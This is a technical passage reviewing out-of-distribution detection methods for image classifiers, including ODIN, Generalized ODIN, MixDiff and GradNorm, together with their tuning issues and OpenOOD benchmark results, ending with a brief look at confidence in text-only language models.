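The last factor is the 1-norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. For an input of three numbers with derivatives of 2, −1 and 0.5, the 1-norm is 3.5. A step with ε = 0.01 then raises the log-score by about 0.035.

The step raises every image's softmax score, but it raises the score more for images with larger gradients. Liang and colleagues measured the 1-norm of the gradient and found that it tends to be larger for normal images than for images in most of their OOD sets. The pattern also held among images with the same softmax score, which matters more because the score alone can't separate those images.

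Suppose a normal image and an OOD image both score 50% at T = 1, with gradient norms of 200 and 50. With ε = 0.0014, the log-scores rise by about 0.28 and 0.07, so the normal image now scores about 66% and the OOD image about 54%.

At high temperature the two halves fit together neatly. The score then depends almost only on the mean gap U₁, so the input step is in effect a step that increases U₁, and ODIN ranks images by approximately

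U₁(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓ U₁(x)‖₁

The first term is a level, and the second is a derivative with respect to the input, weighted by ε. When ε = 0, the detector uses only the level. Liang and colleagues observed that a very large ε also makes detection worse. This is probably because the first-order approximation no longer holds.

The analysis explains how a difference in gradient norms would help, but not why normal images should have the larger norms. The evidence that they do comes from experiments on a few networks and image collections. On a network where OOD images had the larger norms, the input step would bring normal and OOD scores closer together.

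### Results

Liang and colleagues trained several image classifiers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows results for a 100-layer DenseNet. They made the "cropped" sets by cutting patches of 32 by 32 pixels out of larger pictures, and the "resized" sets by shrinking the whole picture.

| Normal images | OOD images | FPR at 95% TPR, MSP | FPR at 95% TPR, ODIN | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ODIN |
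|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 81.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

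The first row shows ODIN's best-known result, which comes from one of the easiest tests, excluding those with noise. For the CIFAR-100 network, ODIN nearly halves the share of resized TinyImageNet images accepted as normal, but it still accepts 44.3% of them.

The last row is closest to a common practical problem, where a classifier is given a new kind of object in the same kind of photograph. ODIN made almost no difference there. The best settings were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is nearly the same as the baseline. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with pictures of an apple, which the network was trained to recognize, and a red pepper, which it was not. The network's logits for the two pictures were very similar.

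Detection seems to get worse as the OOD images get closer to the normal ones, though six sets of images are too few to establish much more than this general direction. Measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance from CIFAR-100 was 0.41 for cropped TinyImageNet and 0.088 for the resized version. "Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks" suggests that this is because a crop shows only a patch of a scene, while a CIFAR image shows a whole object. The distance between the 80 classes and the other 20 was 0.057.

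The gains were smaller on another design, Wide ResNet. With CIFAR-10 as the normal images and cropped TinyImageNet as the OOD images, the FPR at 95% TPR fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. On the resized images it fell from 45.6% to 25.5%, but the AUPR with normal images as the positive class worsened slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%.

ODIN's false alarms can include many of the network's mistakes. When the threshold accepted 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. By these figures, the rejected images included about 360 of the network's roughly 480 mistakes. An observer who sends rejected inputs to a human would therefore also catch many misclassifications, although ODIN was designed for OOD detection.

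### The objection to the tuning

The results above have a serious weakness because ODIN was tuned on examples of each anomaly it was tested on. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on them, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR at 95% TPR. They then tested on the remaining images. The softmax baseline used no OOD examples, and an observer who doesn't know what will go wrong wouldn't have any to tune on.

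In an appendix, they reply that the choice of tuning images hardly matters. Using the CIFAR-10 networks, they tuned the settings on one OOD set and tested them on the others. For DenseNet, the FPR on cropped TinyImageNet was 4.3% for six of the seven tuning sets, including two that contained only random noise. This partly answers the objection, because anyone can generate noise. Settings tuned on the seventh set, cropped LSUN, which consists of patches from photographs of scenes, gave an FPR of 6.6% on cropped TinyImageNet and 14.9%, rather than 7.5%, on the resized version. These figures are still far below the baseline's.

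The paper's list of settings makes the agreement less surprising. For that network, six of the seven sets had the same best values, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014, so the experiment mostly compared detectors with identical settings. The tuning sets were also similar to one another: two versions of TinyImageNet, three collections of scenes and two kinds of noise. The appendix doesn't repeat the test for CIFAR-100, where the settings agree less. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the best temperature was 1,000 for photographs but 1 for noise, so tuning on noise would have produced a different detector.

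ODIN's advantage over the plain softmax score can nearly disappear when the tuning images are very different from the test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier of skin diseases trained on close-up images taken with a dermatoscope. The anomalies to detect were ordinary photographs from phones and digital cameras, but the study tuned ODIN on images of two skin diseases left out of training. The best ε was 0, which turns off the input step. ODIN's AUROC was 74.5%, compared with 74.4% for the plain softmax score.

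Later researchers often avoid tuning by taking the settings from the original paper. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014 because tuning on labelled OOD images would break its own rules. This is reasonable, but 0.0014 was itself tuned on OOD images, for one network and one set of normal images. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the best values ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The choice of ε can affect conclusions. In the same 2026 paper, one correlation for ODIN on ImageNet is positive at the default ε but falls to almost zero at the largest value in the original recipe.

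### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tried to remove the need for OOD images. They argue that the range of possible OOD inputs is too large to cover, so any selection of them can bias the detector.

ODIN fixes T at 1,000 because the benefit levels off as T rises. To choose the step size ε, it tries six values on normal validation images and keeps the one that gives those images the highest total score. This requires no labels or anomalies, but it relies on the earlier finding that normal images gain more from the step than OOD images do, because the procedure doesn't check whether the OOD scores have risen just as much.

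Their second change was to the classifier. They trace overconfidence to the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume that the input belongs to one of its classes. In probability notation,

p(class | normal, x) = p(class and normal | x) / p(normal | x)

In the paper's example, an OOD image has a 10% probability of being normal and a 9% probability of being both normal and a member of the top class. The classifier outputs the ratio of the two, 0.09/0.10, or 90%, which hides the low probabilities that would have shown the image was OOD.

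Hsu and colleagues therefore built each logit as a quotient, hᵢ(x)/g(x), and trained the network in the usual way on normal images. They hoped that hᵢ would behave like the numerator above and g like the denominator. In effect, g is a temperature that the network computes separately for each input. At detection time, they score each image by its largest hᵢ. The most robust version, DeConf-C, computes hᵢ as the cosine of the angle between the image's internal features and a set of learned weights.

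The next table gives the FPR at 95% TPR for DenseNet. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Normal images | OOD images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, untuned | DeConf-C, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7% | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
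| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

ODIN without OOD tuning is only slightly better than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it is much better than the baseline, and it beats the tuned version on two of the three sets.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from an earlier paper that used the same network design but a different training run. Results can vary widely between runs. The copied figure for CIFAR-100 against resized TinyImageNet is 57.4%, while Liang's team reported 44.3% for the same test. Across the three runs behind the untuned CIFAR-10 figures, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points for resized TinyImageNet and 18 for resized LSUN. It is therefore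 hard to tell how much of ODIN's original success came from tuning and how much from the particular network.

DeConf-C has the best figure in every row, but it requires training a new network with a different last layer, whereas ODIN can be added to an existing classifier. On CIFAR-100, the new network's accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

Hsu and colleagues also tested which kinds of difference from the normal images these methods detect. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object from DomainNet, a collection that also contains drawings. The AUROCs were as follows.

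| OOD images | MSP | ODIN, untuned | DeConf-C, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other objects | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of the same objects | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Very rough drawings of the same objects | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

Both methods were better than the baseline at detecting a change in style, but worse at detecting new objects in the familiar style. This agrees with the weak result for the 80 and 20 classes of CIFAR-100. An observer who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar objects may do just as well with the plain MSP.

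Later papers differ on whether to use the input step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) omits it from a version of Generalized ODIN because it made detection worse, and cites an earlier paper with a similar finding about ODIN itself. *VMF-GOS* (2026) still uses the step as part of a newer detector.

### How much access ODIN needs

ODIN works on an existing classifier without retraining, but as published it is a white-box method. Step 2 needs the gradient, and the usual way to compute a gradient requires the model's weights.

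The term "black-box" can be confusing here. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) divides ODIN into a "black-box" variant, which uses only temperature scaling, and a "grey-box" variant, which adds the input step. The observer has the model's logits in the black-box setting and access to all of its parameters in the grey-box setting, where the final decision must use only the softmax output. Few outside observers have access to a model's logits or parameters.

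#### The temperature half

Lee and colleagues write that temperature scaling requires logits. Strictly, the full set of probabilities is enough, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Given probabilities p₁, p₂, … computed at T = 1, an observer can calculate what the model would have returned at any other temperature:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

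The temperature half of ODIN takes one query per input and a little arithmetic, but it needs precise values for every probability, including the tiny ones. In the four-class example above, the logits 10, 9, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.7311, 0.2689, 0.00003 and 0.00003. If the service rounds to four decimals, the last two become zero and the formula gives a score of about 50% at T = 1,000 instead of 25%, so the image looks far more normal than it should. A service that returned only the top five of a hundred probabilities would cause a similar problem, because the mean gap also depends on the other 95.

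How much does temperature achieve alone? The appendix on tuning contains an answer, although Liang and colleagues don't present it that way. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the best settings on cropped LSUN were T = 1,000 and ε = 0. The results with those settings therefore show the effect of temperature by itself, and the results with the settings tuned on the other sets show both halves together. These are the FPRs at 95% TPR:

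| OOD images | MSP | Temperature only | Temperature and input step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

On this network, most of the improvement came from temperature scaling, which an observer with full probabilities can compute. The input step reduced the remaining error by a third to a half in four cases and increased it in the fifth.

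The gain from temperature was much smaller in a broader test. Gomes and colleagues tuned the temperature on iSUN alone and then averaged the results over eight OOD sets, some of them harder than those above. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR at 95% TPR fell from 47.5% to 33.2%. Across six combinations of network and normal images, the average FPR fell only from 55.1% to 49.7%, and the average AUROC stayed at 84.8%. For a network trained on SVHN, the AUROC fell from 92.3% to 87.3%. Temperature scaling takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but an observer should compare it with the plain MSP on some known anomalies before relying on it.

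#### The derivative half

An observer without the weights can approximate the gradient by finite differences, which takes 3,073 queries for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. ODIN then needs one more query for the altered image. Checking 10,000 images of this size would take about 31 million queries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, the gradient takes 150,529 queries.

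Attackers who estimate derivatives from a network's outputs also need many queries, and have found ways to use fewer. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) calls the full estimate "usually prohibitive" and describes the ZOO attack, which estimates only some of the derivatives at each step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, suggests training a local model to predict which pixel will have the largest effect. These methods help less with ODIN, because an attacker needs only some change that fools the network, while ODIN's gain is a sum over the whole image. Changing a random tenth of the image's values would produce about a tenth of the gain. An observer could multiply the result by ten to estimate the full sum, but this would add sampling error to a difference that is already small.

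Perturbing only the pixels that matter most doesn't help either. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) proposes I-ODIN, a variant that does this, but it picks the pixels by their gradients, so the observer would have to estimate the gradient first. *AdaSCALE* (2025) changes a few random or unimportant pixels, but it measures the response in the network's internal activations, which a service doesn't return.

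The limited precision of image files is another obstacle. Ordinary files store 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, or about 0.0039. That is just below the largest ε in the original experiments and nearly three times the usual 0.0014. If a service accepts only such files, ODIN's usual step would round to zero.

Random variation in the outputs makes the estimate worse, because finite differences divide it by the step size. With a step of 0.0039, a fluctuation of 0.001 in the log-score becomes an error of about 0.26 in the derivative, which could easily reverse its sign. A provider may even add such variation on purpose. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* proposes this as a defence against attackers, but it would hinder an honest observer just as much.

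*AEVA* (2021) nevertheless uses query-based gradients to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network return an attacker's chosen label. It replaces the exact input gradient with a Monte Carlo estimate, obtained by sending several inputs and combining the outputs. This makes more sense for backdoors than for OOD inputs, because the observer examines a model only once, however much the model is used later, while ODIN would need a new gradient for every input.

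#### A query-only alternative

Of the published methods that need only queries, MixDiff, by Lee and colleagues, seems closest to ODIN. It makes large changes to the image instead of estimating the effects of thousands of tiny ones.

To check an image that the model labels "bus", MixDiff blends it with another image, such as a camel, and records how uncertain the model becomes. It then blends the same camel into a few known bus images and records the uncertainty again. If the model loses more confidence on the suspect image than on the real buses, this is evidence that the suspect image is OOD. The method averages the difference over several added images and several blending proportions, then adds it to an ordinary score such as the MSP. With ten added images and three proportions, this would take 30 extra queries, compared with more than 3,000 for a finite-difference gradient. The observer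 can run the blends of real buses through the model in advance, but needs a few labelled examples of every class.

MixDiff is mathematically linked to ODIN. Lee and colleagues expand the score of a blended image and find that the leading term is a derivative of the score with respect to the input, taken along the line from the suspect image to the one blended into it. MixDiff therefore measures the derivative in a few directions that the observer picks, while ODIN needs it with respect to every number in the image. For heavier blends, second derivatives matter too.

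They also prove, for a simple linear model with two classes, that if an OOD input gets a higher confidence than a real example, there is a blending image that reverses the order. The proof doesn't help an observer find that image, and in their experiments they used other images from the same batch. They report that when logits were available, MixDiff improved every output-based score they tried. With probabilities alone, MixDiff combined with entropy beat a temperature-scaled score that requires logits.

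ODIN treats a strong response to its input step as a sign that an image is normal, whereas MixDiff treats a strong response to blending as a sign that an image is OOD. MixDiff's theory is that a mistaken prediction depends on a few misleading features and weakens sharply when something disturbs them. In one of its examples, the model confidently labels a train as a bus, and the evidence for "bus" drops quickly once a camel is mixed in. The two findings are compatible because ODIN's step is tiny and designed to raise confidence, while blending is a large change that usually lowers it. But an observer can't tell what unusual sensitivity to the input means without knowing how normal inputs respond to the same change.

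## How the two detectors fared in later tests

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on images they chose. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran about 40 methods through the same tests. They also compared the set-ups of more than 100 earlier papers and found no consistent pattern in the choice of images. They criticize several papers, including the original ODIN paper, for tuning detectors on the same OOD sets used to test them.

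### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD divides OOD images into near-OOD images, which resemble the normal ones, and far-OOD images, which differ from them in both content and appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which also show particular objects. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, because ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to separate the sets by content. "Near" therefore means "hard to detect" here. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images picked by hand. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

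A detector with adjustable settings may use validation images that include OOD examples, but those examples must come from categories that do not appear in the test. For the CIFAR classifiers, the OOD examples are 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 held-out categories. These rules are stricter than ODIN's original procedure but still lenient. With ImageNet, for example, the OOD validation images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets.

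The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the sets in each group. "Temperature only" divides the logits by a temperature that calibrates the classifier, with no input step. The last column shows the best of the 20 detectors that work on a normally trained classifier. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Normal images | OOD group | MSP (2016) | Temperature only (2017) | ODIN (2017) | Best of 20 |
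|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 88.1% | 82.9% | 90.6% (KNN, 2022) |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 91.0% | 88.0% | 93.5% (ViM, 2022) |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 81.1% (highest logit, 2022) |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% (RMDS, 2021) |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% (temperature only) |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.9% (ASH, 2023) |
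| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 77.1% | 74.8% | 78.2% (ASH, 2023) |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 95.7% (ASH, 2023) |

KNN, ViM and RMDS compare the network's internal features for an image with those of the training images. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. All four need access to the network's internals.

On near-OOD images, the best detectors beat the 2016 baseline by less than three percentage points, and in two of the four cases the best one uses only the outputs. The gains on far-OOD images are larger, reaching ten points on ImageNet. No detector is best on every test. ASH, the best on ImageNet, scores only 75.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and it loses much of its advantage when the classifier is a transformer, a newer type of network.

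ODIN falls below the baseline on near-OOD images in all four cases and on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, but beats it on the other three far-OOD groups. Generalized ODIN is similarly uneven, reaching 95.5% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but only 70.8% on near-OOD images for ImageNet, five points below the MSP.

Temperature scaling alone beats the MSP in every row, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. This is more encouraging than the mixed results of Gomes and colleagues, who tuned the temperature for detection instead of calibration. An observer with the full set of probabilities should probably try a moderate temperature before trying 1,000.

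### Why ODIN lost its lead

Zhang and colleagues do not explain ODIN's poor results, but their rules removed two of its original advantages. ODIN can no longer use images from the test sets for tuning. The benchmark also leaves out the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, where ODIN had some of its best early figures, because obvious artefacts in those images make detection trivial.

The high temperature may also discard useful information. A near-OOD image may resemble two classes about equally, which puts the second-highest logit close to the highest. The MSP then falls sharply, while ODIN's score barely changes because it reflects the average gap between the highest logit and the others. This would fit the original experiment with 80 classes of CIFAR-100, in which the best temperature for detecting the other 20 classes was 1.

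Tuning should have kept ODIN from doing much worse than the MSP baseline, because the two are identical when T = 1 and there is no input step. Either the tuning search left out those settings or the validation images were a poor guide to the test images.

### Harder tests in 2026

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 11 detectors with their own, which measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the training images' internal features. They used OpenOOD's image sets and tuned the adjustable detectors on Gaussian noise. With a transformer called Swin-T, the average FPR at 95% TPR was 57.9% for both the MSP and a recent variant of ODIN, and 39.2% for the new detector. Detectors often look best in their designers' own tests, but that bias is less likely to explain the tie between the MSP and the ODIN variant.

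A harder near-OOD test comes from ImageNet's own labelling errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two trained annotators examined each image, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. These images came through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in source or style.

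Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, including the MSP but not ODIN, on eight networks trained or adapted for ImageNet. The lowest FPR at 95% TPR was 64.4%, and the lowest on ResNet-50, an older network, was 80.2%. They also tested models that match images to text, but no combination of model and detector got below 51%.

These images are extreme cases that had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. The annotators could not settle on a label for 980 of the candidates. But the errors also slightly affect other benchmarks. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the ImageNet validation set, from which OpenOOD takes its normal images. If a detector correctly flags one of them, OpenOOD counts it as a false alarm.

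### Errors with other causes

OpenOOD's main test measures only whether a detector can spot new classes. Users of a classifier usually want to know whether its answer is wrong, and a blurred photograph of a dog can cause an error just as a new kind of animal can. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* notes that four separate research fields work on detecting failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. It argues that tests should include errors on familiar classes under changed conditions, because it is unrealistic to expect every failure to come from a new class. In its comparison of detectors across these causes of error, the plain softmax score performed best overall.

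Later work supports the same conclusion. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), a paper on models that combine several kinds of input, cites recent studies in which methods optimized for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures. Shin and Kim's comparison also supports the baseline.

A detector's score can depend on what the tester wants it to flag. In a second set of tests, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's own classes to the normal images. They argue that a good detector should accept these pictures because the correct label is still one the classifier can give. Most detectors' AUROCs on near-OOD images fell by more than ten points, and the MSP's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

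However, the classifier labelled only 54% of the images in this wider normal set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. The classifier had therefore probably mislabelled many of the images that the MSP flagged. The benchmark counts these as false alarms, but a user worried about errors would want them flagged.

### The "wrong question" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix this confusion. A classifier's probabilities describe its uncertainty about which of its labels to choose. Whether the input comes from a different distribution is a separate question, and ordinary training doesn't require the classifier to learn to answer it.

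Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and a detector flags any image with an MSP below 80%.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph of a cat | 1.2 | 1.0 | 55% | Flag |
| Clear photograph of a fox | 1.0 | 5.0 | 98% | Accept |

The detector flags the cat, which is normal but hard to recognize, and accepts the fox, which is unfamiliar but has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. No threshold would classify both images correctly, because the fox has the higher score. Raising the temperature doesn't help. With two classes, the score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so the fox ranks higher at every temperature. ODIN's input step could reverse the order only if it raised the cat's score far more than the fox's.

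Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Many normal ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, so more than one label may be correct and classifiers are less certain. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. On photographs of striped patterns, these kinds of score did no better than chance, because the networks were as confident about the stripes as about normal images. Across all their ImageNet tests, which covered 14 networks, detectors using these scores accepted an average of more than 60% of OOD images as normal at the usual threshold.

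They also tested a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scores based on its outputs accepted more than 95% of the examples in one OOD collection and more than 92% in the other, compared with 95% for random guessing.

A model can be uncertain about the right answer even when the input is normal, as an experiment in *OpenOOD v1.5* shows. The model estimated a person's age from a photograph by assigning a probability to every age from 0 to 100. The MSP had an AUROC of 39.7% at distinguishing faces from pictures of places, so the model tended to be more confident about the places. This is probably because a face rarely reveals an exact age, so the model spreads its probabilities over many ages.

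White-box access doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could learn to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any features that distinguish cats from dogs.

#### The reply

*A Call to Reflect* defends these scores on the grounds that observers seldom care about novelty for its own sake. If the classifier is calibrated, its answer for the blurred cat has a 45% chance of being wrong, so a user would want that image flagged. This argument seems right for misclassification detection, but it doesn't help with the fox, which gets a wrong label and a high score.

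Training on more classes can help with cases like the fox. A network that must tell foxes from dogs has to learn the difference, and one trained on a thousand classes misses fewer such differences. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection. But in their hardest ImageNet test, even the largest network left an error of more than 5% that no detector using its features could remove. They measured this by training a simple classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images, which gives it information that no real detector would have.

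The defender can also ask what answering the right question would involve. By Bayes' rule, for a given input x,

p(OOD | x) is proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Here p(x) is how likely the input is under the training distribution, and p(x | OOD) is how likely it is among anomalies. Nobody can calculate p(x | OOD) without assuming something about what anomalies look like. Li and colleagues use this formula to criticize detectors that model only the normal inputs, but they concede that representative examples of future anomalies are often impossible to get. Their objection therefore applies to almost any detector, and an observer who can't describe the expected anomalies has no obviously better method. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a high MSP as evidence that an input is familiar.

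### Certainty far from the training data

The fox scores high because it happens to resemble one of the classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network gives high confidence to some inputs that don't resemble any class. These inputs are more literally "far" than OpenOOD's far-OOD images, because the numbers in them are very large.

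A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of t. As long as no unit switches, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V and the vector a change when a unit switches, so the input space is divided into a finite number of regions with a different V and a in each. Now multiply the input by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a ray from zero. Beyond some point the input stays in one region for good, and the logits are

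f(αx) = αVx + a

As α grows, the constant a becomes negligible, and the gap between the top logit and any other increases in proportion to α. The softmax probability of the top class therefore approaches 100%.

Suppose the two logits along such a ray are eventually 2α and α + 3, so the gap is α − 3. The network gives each class 50% at α = 3, but gives the first class 88% at α = 5 and 99.9% at α = 10. A temperature of 1,000 only delays this, and by α = 10,000 the top probability is above 99.99%. Hein and colleagues point out that ODIN's temperature scaling can't detect these inputs, especially since its input step moves them toward greater confidence.

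The theorem requires that V never has two identical rows, because identical rows would keep the corresponding logits a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. The result holds for almost every direction, and the exceptions are rays along which the two highest logits grow at exactly the same rate. The proof covers the usual layers of image classifiers from that period but not the attention layers of transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

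The theorem also requires that the inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so, as the paper acknowledges, the theorem does not directly apply to images. It gives no estimate of how large α must be, and it does not imply that a photograph of an unfamiliar object will get a high score. Evidence on whether such photographs get high scores has to come from experiments such as OpenOOD's.

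The theorem matters more for sensor readings and tables of figures, which may have no fixed upper limit. If a device switches from volts to millivolts, every reading is multiplied by 1,000, and a ReLU classifier's confidence may be close to 100%. An observer who sees the inputs can catch this with a simple range check, without using the model's confidence.

Developers can also change the network or its training, which an outside observer can't do. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones as inputs move away from the data, and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily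 high.

### Whether gradients add information

If the outputs can mislead, derivatives might provide information that the outputs don't. ODIN uses a derivative only to alter the image. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient as the score, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. They reported that it reduced the average FPR at 95% TPR by up to 16.33% compared with the previous best method.

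GradNorm measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It then computes the derivative of this divergence with respect to each weight in the network's last layer and adds up the absolute values. A large total indicates a normal image.

Because the last layer is linear, the total can be written as a product. If h is the list of internal features that enter the last layer, and there are C classes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then

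GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|

The first factor in GradNorm is the sum of the absolute values of the features, and the second depends only on the output probabilities. When only the top class has a probability above 1/C, the second factor equals 2(MSP − 1/C). For many confident predictions, GradNorm is therefore a rescaled MSP multiplied by the size of the features.

For example, probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% make the second factor about 0.66. With these probabilities, an image whose features sum to 30 gets a score of about 20, and one whose features sum to 20 gets about 13. The MSP is the same for both images, so it can't separate them. GradNorm can because their features differ in size, which anyone with access to the network can read without computing a gradient.

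This supports the general claim in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) that researchers had wrongly credited gradients for the success of gradient-based detectors. The paper also proposes a detector without gradients and reports that it was more accurate and faster than earlier baselines.

Feature size is not a reliable clue either. In OpenOOD's main test, GradNorm's AUROC for far-OOD images on ImageNet was 90.3%, compared with 85.2% for the MSP. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm scored only 57.6% for far-OOD images and 54.9% for near-OOD images, while the MSP scored 90.7% and 88.0%. Since GradNorm's second factor is closely related to the MSP, the feature sizes must have caused most of this shortfall.

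An outsider can't use finite differences to estimate GradNorm, because they can't change the model's weights. But if they can see the full set of probabilities, they can calculate its second factor exactly and are missing only the feature size.

Gradients from earlier layers do not reduce to such a simple product and may contain more information. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* compares gradients, activations and loss values layer by layer, and reports that gradients distinguish anomalous inputs best. It computes the gradients with deliberately confusing labels, and finds that they are larger for OOD images than for in-distribution ones, whereas GradNorm finds them smaller. Both results can be true because the two methods calculate gradients differently, but an observer can't treat a large gradient as a general warning sign.

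*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) takes the derivative of the top logit with respect to the internal features and finds that a few features account for an unusually large share of it when the image is OOD. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 iNaturalist images on a ResNet-50. In a standard ResNet-50, the last set of features feeds directly into a linear layer, so the derivative with respect to those features is just the weights for the predicted class. Two images with the same predicted label would have identical derivatives, even if only one was OOD. If the paper used those features, its measurements could differ between the two collections only because the network assigned them different labels, which an observer with black-box access can already see.

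## Confidence and consistency in language models that return only text

Almost every detector described so far needs at least the probability of the model's answer. Many language-model services return only text, so an observer has to estimate the model's confidence from that text.

Even if the model returned probabilities, these alone could understate its confidence, because one meaning can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "France's capital is Paris" 25% of the time. The most likely wording has a probability of only 40%, which looks like doubt, although all three answers mean the same thing.

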